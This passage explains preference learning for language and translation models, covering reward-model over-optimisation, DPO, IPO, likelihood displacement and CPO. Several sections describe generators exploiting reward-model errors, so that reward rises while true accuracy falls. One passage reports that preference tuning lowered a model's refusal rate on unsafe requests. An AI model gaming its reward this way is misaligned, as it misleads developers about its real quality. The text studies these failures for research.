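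High variance doesn't help either if the reward model is inaccurate. In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every generator. It produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in the true reward. The best reward model also depended on the generator, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for all generators.

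Low variance in the scores does no harm in best-of-N, where only their order matters. This may partly explain why a test like RewardBench 2, which measures whether a reward model picks the best of four answers, can predict performance in some uses better than in others.

### What the remedies achieve

The KL penalty mainly limits how far training goes. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score at any given divergence stayed the same, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty can still prevent the gold score from declining if developers know roughly where it peaks. But divergence measures any change in the output distribution, useful or not, and a small, targeted change can exploit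 a reward model while adding little divergence.

Ensembles combine several reward models, for example by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. Averaging only reduces errors that the models don't share. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five models lowers the variance to 0.68, and adding more models can't lower it below 0.6.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles of reward models on human preference data and found that they reduce exploitation but don't prevent several real examples of it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a generator trained on the combined judgements of several language models at first got better at GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With more training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as also happened with a single judge.

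Ensembles did better in translation. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank. Raters judged the resulting translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding. The best ensemble included metrics that count matching words or characters, whose errors probably differ from those of neural metrics. Choosing from 128 candidates is also much weaker optimisation than a long training run, so there was less opportunity to exploit errors that all the metrics share.

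A more direct way to deal with the cause is to collect new comparisons of the kinds of answers that optimisation has led to. Gao and colleagues calculate from their curve that dividing a training run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. Four rounds would add about 1.39βd. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up.

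Razin and colleagues measured the effect of training a reward model on the generator's own answers, though only for a single round. Training entirely on these answers raised the reward model's accuracy on such answers from 58.7% to 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy on UltraFeedback's from 76.2% to 63.0%. When the generator's answers made up 75% of the training data, the reward model kept nearly all of the gain and lost only three points on UltraFeedback. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the generator's answers worked poorly for training the generator, and using them tended to lead to over-optimisation. New labels can correct a reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers, but if the judges prefer padded or plausible-looking answers, more of their labels will only make the model learn that preference more reliably.

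## Training the generator directly on comparisons

A generator that assigns probabilities already scores every output by its log-probability. A pairwise loss can therefore train the generator directly, without first fitting a separate scoring model and then optimising the generator against it. Translation researchers tried this in 2016, seven years before direct preference optimisation made the idea popular for language models.

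### One judgement at a time

PRO needs a reference translation for every tuning sentence so that it can score the whole pool. A user of a translation service gives much less information, perhaps an opinion of the one translation shown. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) studies a learner that receives only the loss of a single output it has produced. "Bandit" refers to slot machines, where a gambler sees what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid.

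That learner needed a numerical grade for each translation, and it learned slowly. In *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP* (2016), Sokolov, Kreutzer, Lo and Riezler replaced the grade with a comparison. Their generator is linear, with the probabilities

p_w(y | x) = exp(w · φ(x, y)) / Z(x).

In each round the learner draws one output y from p_w and another, y′, from p₋w, the same model with the sign of every weight reversed. The first draw favours outputs that the model scores highly and the second favours those it scores poorly. A judge then compares them. The loss Δ is 1 if y is worse than y′ and 0 otherwise, and training minimises its average,

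E[Δ(y, y′)], with y drawn from p_w and y′ from p₋w.

This is the probability that the model gets a sampled pair the wrong way round. Each judgement gives an estimate of the gradient, and the update is

w ← w − γ × Δ × (d − d̄),

where γ is the step size, d is the difference vector φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′), and d̄ is the average difference vector over all the pairs the model might have drawn. A single step may go in a bad direction, but on average the steps follow the true slope.

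In the earlier *il ne va pas* example, the weights start at [0.05, 0]. Suppose the learner draws "she not go" from p_w (probability 0.37) and "he does not go" from p₋w (probability 0.34). The judge prefers the second translation, so Δ = 1. The difference vector is [3, −7], and the average difference vector is about [0.29, −0.32]. With γ = 0.01, the new weights are about [0.023, 0.067]. The three candidates now score 0.60 for "he does not go", 0.31 for "he goes not" and 0.20 for "she not go", which matches the gold order. If the judge had preferred "she not go", the weights would not have changed.

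Sokolov and colleagues compared this learner with two that receive a grade for one output per round. One minimises the expected loss, and the other minimises a cross-entropy, which is convex. In the translation tests, a French-English system trained on parliamentary debates had to adapt to news commentary. The chunking task is to mark the noun phrases in a sentence. The table gives each learner's test scores and the number of rounds it took to reach its best score on development data.

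| Task | Expected loss | Pairwise | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 5,000-best lists, BLEU | 26.89 (3.8 million) | 27.45 (1.2 million) | 27.63 (1.2 million) |
| Translation, new search after each update, BLEU | 26.67 (370,000) | 27.33 (115,000) | 27.13 (281,000) |
| Chunking, F-score | 92.3 (7.5 million) | 91.4 (4.7 million) | 89.1 (5.9 million) |
| Handwriting, letters wrong | 26.1% (14.4 million) | 33.2% (9.3 million) | 25.7% (37.9 million) |
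| Text classification, errors | 3.1% (2.0 million) | 8.3% (0.5 million) | 3.5% (1.1 million) |

The pairwise learner was fastest or tied for fastest on every task, but it was clearly the worst on handwriting and text classification. A learner that levels off early at a poor score counts as fast by this measure. Each pairwise round also requires the judge to read two outputs. If speed is measured by outputs read instead of rounds, the pairwise learner keeps its lead in the second translation test but loses it in chunking.

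Cross-entropy, the convex objective, did not converge fastest, although standard theory predicts that it should. In *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) looked for the reason by measuring how much the updates varied. In translation, the variance for pairwise learning was about an eighth of that for expected loss, and the variance for cross-entropy was larger by several orders of magnitude. Cross-entropy divides each update by the probability of the sampled output, so an improbable output can cause a huge step.

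In these experiments, a program rather than a person compared the two translations, using smoothed sentence-level BLEU against references hidden from the learner. Its judgments were always consistent, whereas WMT's judges often disagreed. Even the fastest translation run took 115,000 comparisons, nearly twice as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected from people for their summaries.

### The same idea with a neural translator

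Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, applied the method to neural translation, where it became difficult to sample a useful bad output. A neural translator chooses one word at a time, and reversing its ranking of possible words at every position produces gibberish, from which it learns little. They therefore reversed the ranking at one random position and sampled the other words normally.

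Again with simulated feedback, the pairwise learner gained 1.4 to 1.8 BLEU on news commentary, peaking after 8,000 to 22,000 rounds. Expected loss took at least 317,000 rounds but gained 2.3 to 2.9 BLEU, and up to 4.1 when the researchers subtracted the average past reward from each new one. On TED talks, the pairwise gain was at most 0.26 BLEU and not statistically significant, while expected loss gained more than 4. One badly chosen word is easy to spot, so these comparisons may have taught the learner little about choosing between two reasonable translations. PRO had the same problem with pairs that contained garbage translations.

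Both versions go on sampling new outputs as they learn. The methods that became popular later mostly use a fixed set of pairs.

### Ranking losses for summaries

Two methods from 2022 apply a hinge loss to the log-probabilities of whole summaries. BRIO, by Yixin Liu and colleagues, generates several candidates for each article and sorts them by ROUGE. It scores each candidate by its log-probability divided by a power of its length, and the loss requires a larger gap in score between candidates that are further apart in rank. Shen and Joshi had also made the required gap depend on rank when they reranked parses.

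SLiC, by Yao Zhao and colleagues, includes the simpler loss

max(0, δ − log π(a | x) + log π(b | x)),

where π is the generator, a is the candidate more similar to the reference, b is the other one and δ is a margin. Both methods add a second term, because a model could order its candidates correctly and still forget how to write. BRIO keeps the ordinary training loss on reference summaries. SLiC can use that loss or a penalty for moving away from the original model.

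### Deriving DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the DPO loss in four steps from the KL-penalised objective of reinforcement learning.

First, take the best generator for that objective, with reference model π_ref and penalty λ, and write out its normalising constant Z(x) (Rafailov and colleagues write β for λ):

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(s(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

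We can check that this is the best generator by rewriting the objective as λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. The formula for π* is impractical for generating text because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer.

Second, turn the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

s(x, y) = λ log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x).

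So any generator π is optimal for some score, and the first term gives that score up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call this term the implicit reward.

Third, subtract the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The term λ log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels:

m = λ [log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) − log(π(b | x)/π_ref(b | x))].

Fourth, treat this like any other Bradley-Terry score gap. If a is the preferred answer, the loss is the usual logistic loss

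log(1 + exp(−m)).

Each log-probability is easy to compute, so training needs neither a reward model nor new samples from the generator. The constant that cancels is the kind of offset that pairwise training never determines. Under mild conditions, any Bradley-Terry score can therefore be written as an implicit reward without changing the preferences it predicts. The loss has no KL-divergence term, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the constraint enters only through the reference model.

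The derivation shows that DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the network can represent any distribution, and the data cover all the answers that matter. With real data, the two methods can produce different models. A reward model scores new answers to new prompts during training, whereas DPO trains only on the answers in its pairs.

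### A worked pair

These invented log-probabilities describe two answers of about 20 words each, with λ = 0.1.

| | Preferred answer a | Rejected answer b | Score gap m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −42 | −40 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Generator, early in training | −41 | −43 | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| Generator, later | −45 | −50 | 0.7 | 0.403 |

Training starts from the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero at first, even though b is more than seven times as likely as a. In the second row, a's log-probability has risen by 1 and b's has fallen by 3. Their rewards are 0.1 and −0.3, so the gap is 0.4 and the predicted probability that a judge prefers a to b is 0.60.

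The slope of the loss is λ times the pull of the logistic loss, which is 0.40 here. The update raises log π(a | x) and lowers log π(b | x) with equal force, which weakens as the gap widens. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weakening, the model could degenerate.

A small λ allows large changes. With λ = 0.1, predicting a preference for a with probability 0.73 requires a gap of 1, so the odds of a against b must grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Spread over 20 words, that is about half a unit of log-probability per word.

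### The first results

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models at the time. In a controlled test, models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a classifier supplied the true reward. Over 22 training runs across several methods, DPO reached the highest reward at every KL divergence. It also beat PPO trained on the true reward. That version of PPO was maximising the same quantity the test measured, so its lower score must come from imperfect optimisation rather than a bad reward model.

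The DPO experiments on summarizing Reddit posts used a six-billion-parameter model and Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. People comparing the two directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

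These results showed that DPO, a much simpler method, could compete with PPO. They are weaker evidence that DPO is better, because the comparison depends on how well PPO was tuned. On a dialogue task, the researchers could find no setting in which a publicly available PPO model beat the base model, so they used the best of 128 samples as a substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well as this substitute or better.

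### Preferred answers can become less likely

In the last row of the worked example, the loss has fallen again, but the preferred answer's log-probability has also fallen, from −42 to −45. The model is now 20 times less likely to write that answer than before training. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, and the rejected answer's log-probability fell further.

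*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It happens easily because two answers to one prompt usually share many words and have similar internal representations, so an update that makes one less likely tends to affect the other. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds it on test data as well as training pairs.

*Unintentional Unalignment* calls this effect benign if the lost probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, such as answers that mean the same thing. But the effect can also be catastrophic, even with one prompt and single-token answers. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". In a more realistic test, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to others lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

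An answer's probability should sometimes fall. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, an answer becomes more likely only if its score exceeds λ log Z(x), which is at least the average score of the reference model's answers. If a judge picks the better of two poor answers, both should become less likely. But the comparison doesn't show whether the answers were poor, and DPO uses no other information about their quality.

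The simplest remedy is to add the ordinary training loss on the preferred answer, as BRIO does with reference summaries. This directly raises the answer's probability, but it also trains the model to imitate that answer, which is wrong when it was only the less bad of two.

### Labels that look certain

If judges always prefer a to b, the logistic loss has no minimum at a finite gap between their scores, so DPO keeps pushing b's probability towards zero, whatever the value of λ. The KL penalty that motivated the method does not change this limit. Unanimous preferences may be rare among people, but most pairs in datasets have only one label, which the loss treats the same way as a unanimous preference.

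Reward models are trained with the same loss, but training in two stages gives some protection. Developers usually train the reward model for only one pass over the data, which keeps its scores finite, and then apply the KL penalty to those scores. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), training without a reward model removes an important source of regularisation.

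Identity preference optimisation, or IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes what the generator maximises. Instead of a score, it uses the probability of winning a comparison against an answer from some fixed distribution μ, again minus a KL penalty, here with weight τ. The best generator is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(average win probability of y / τ).

A win probability can't exceed 1, so even a unanimous preference has a limited effect. Consider only a and b, each equally common under μ, with a always preferred. An answer beats a copy of itself half the time, so a wins 75% of its comparisons on average and b wins 25%. The difference is 0.5, and the log-odds of a against b should therefore rise by 0.5/τ. The IPO loss aims at exactly this value:

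(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where h is the gap in log-ratios, the same quantity as m without the factor λ.

With τ = 0.1, the target is 5. In the worked example, h is 4 early in training, so IPO would widen the gap. Later h is 7, so IPO would narrow the gap, while DPO would widen it further. If only 70% of judges prefer a, the average loss over all the judgements is lowest at h = 2. The win probabilities of 60% and 40% also give h = 2.

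IPO doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, because it uses average win probabilities, which exist even when preferences form cycles. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the IPO reward as an answer's probability of beating a random answer from the reference model. This reward is a kind of Borda count, so it depends on which other answers are in the pool. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula in which the IPO solution depends on the sampling distribution as well as the preferences and the reference model.

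With a fixed target, a model can reach zero loss and still favour the rejected output. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds the same margin to whatever gap the reference model starts with. In the worked example, the reference model favours b by 2. With τ = 0.1 the margin is 5, so a model trained to zero loss would favour a by 3. With τ = 0.5 the margin is only 1, so the model would still favour b by 1.

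IPO also doesn't stop the preferred answer from becoming less likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the loss controls the ratio of the two answers' probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. The evidence that IPO avoids overfitting is limited. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, cites a synthetic experiment in which DPO overfits and IPO doesn't.

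### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model for the generator to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues suspected this in 2023, when the quality of their dialogue model declined slightly late in training. A later study led by Rafailov, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that quality first rises and then falls as the generator moves away from the reference model. This happened with DPO, IPO and SLiC's loss, often before the end of the first pass through the data.

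The cause is similar to that in reinforcement learning. The pairs determine the implicit reward only for the answers they contain, so when training moves probability from those answers to others, no comparison shows whether the others are any good. A reward model would at least score them, though perhaps wrongly. New comparisons of the current generator's answers help too, but they bring back much of the work that DPO avoids.

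### Implicit and explicit reward models

A DPO model can also serve as a judge, since its implicit reward ranks answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with ordinary, explicit reward models. Both kinds started from the same language models and were trained on the same pairs with the same loss, so they differed only in the formula for the score.

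In a small test, researchers wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

An explicit reward model's score depends on the network's vector for the whole answer, and paraphrases have similar vectors. An implicit reward is a sum over the particular words in the answer. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others that could take its place, including its synonyms. Razin and colleagues show that an update can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred answer. In a simplified setting with fixed vectors and one-word answers, they prove that an implicit model learns nothing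 about words missing from its training data.

They then trained six language models, with one to eight billion parameters, on ordinary conversations or maths. The table gives the average accuracy. "Reworded" covers paraphrases and translations of test answers for the conversation models, and another set of maths answers for the maths models.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
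| Conversation (UltraFeedback) | same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | reworded | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | conversation and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit models do worse in some settings, but they scored ten points higher when models trained on conversation had to judge maths and code. The researchers have no explanation for this and leave it to later work.

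They do rule out one popular explanation for the weakness of implicit models, that a generator has to learn to write good answers before it can recognise them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is hard to find but easy to check. Implicit models told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than explicit models, but could not produce a single correct route. This is consistent with the theory. To give correct answers a reward advantage of δ, a model needs to raise their total probability by at most a factor of exp(δ/λ), so a probability that starts at one in a billion can stay negligible.

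These tests measure how accurately a model judges outputs, not how well it generates them. They suggest one reason why DPO might produce a worse generator than reinforcement learning.

### Preference-tuned translation

In 2024, Haoran Xu and colleagues brought direct methods back to translation with contrastive preference optimisation (CPO). They had found that human reference translations were sometimes worse than a good model's output, and training on the worse ones teaches a model to imitate mistakes. CPO instead compares three translations of each sentence: the reference, one by GPT-4 and one by the model to be trained. Two reference-free neural metrics score all three. CPO then uses the highest-scoring translation as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and leaves the third out of training.

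The loss is

log(1 + exp(−λ [log π(a | x) − log π(b | x)])) − log π(a | x).

The first part of the CPO loss is DPO without the reference model, which saves memory and computation. The second is the ordinary training loss on the preferred translation, which helps keep that translation's likelihood from falling. In the worked example, DPO starts with a gap of zero, but CPO starts at −0.2 because, without a reference model, it compares the two probabilities directly, and b is more likely.

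After CPO training on about 22,000 sentences, the 13-billion-parameter model ALMA matched or beat GPT-4 and the winners of recent WMT competitions on automatic metrics. But the evaluation metrics included the ones used to choose the training pairs. Training can raise scores by taking advantage of a metric's errors, just as selection did in Kovacs and colleagues' tests.

In 2024, Hippolyte Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that training with CPO gave better results than ordinary training on good translations, according to the metric that had labelled the pairs. Other metrics sometimes did not show this advantage, especially those that count matching words. The results were more consistent when all the candidates came from the model being trained. This fits Razin, Wang and colleagues' finding that a reward model needs to be accurate on the generator's own answers.

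Good translations of a sentence resemble one another, so training the model to make the rejected one less likely can also move it away from the style of the preferred one. Xu and colleagues call this over-rejection. In X-ALMA, a later model for 50 languages, they reduced the penalty on rejected translations that were close to the preferred ones.

By 2025, preference training was an established stage in building translation models. Tower+, a family of models for translation and general use, went through it after training on example translations and before a final stage of reinforcement learning.

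In a 2025 study, Di Wu, Yibin Lei and Christof Monz trained a model so that its log-probabilities for several translations of one sentence correlate with a metric's quality scores. This method uses the size of the differences between scores as well as their order, so it is closer to listwise than to pairwise learning. With 2,000 examples for each language direction, they reported improvements on a range of metrics and in human evaluation, even for models already tuned for translation.
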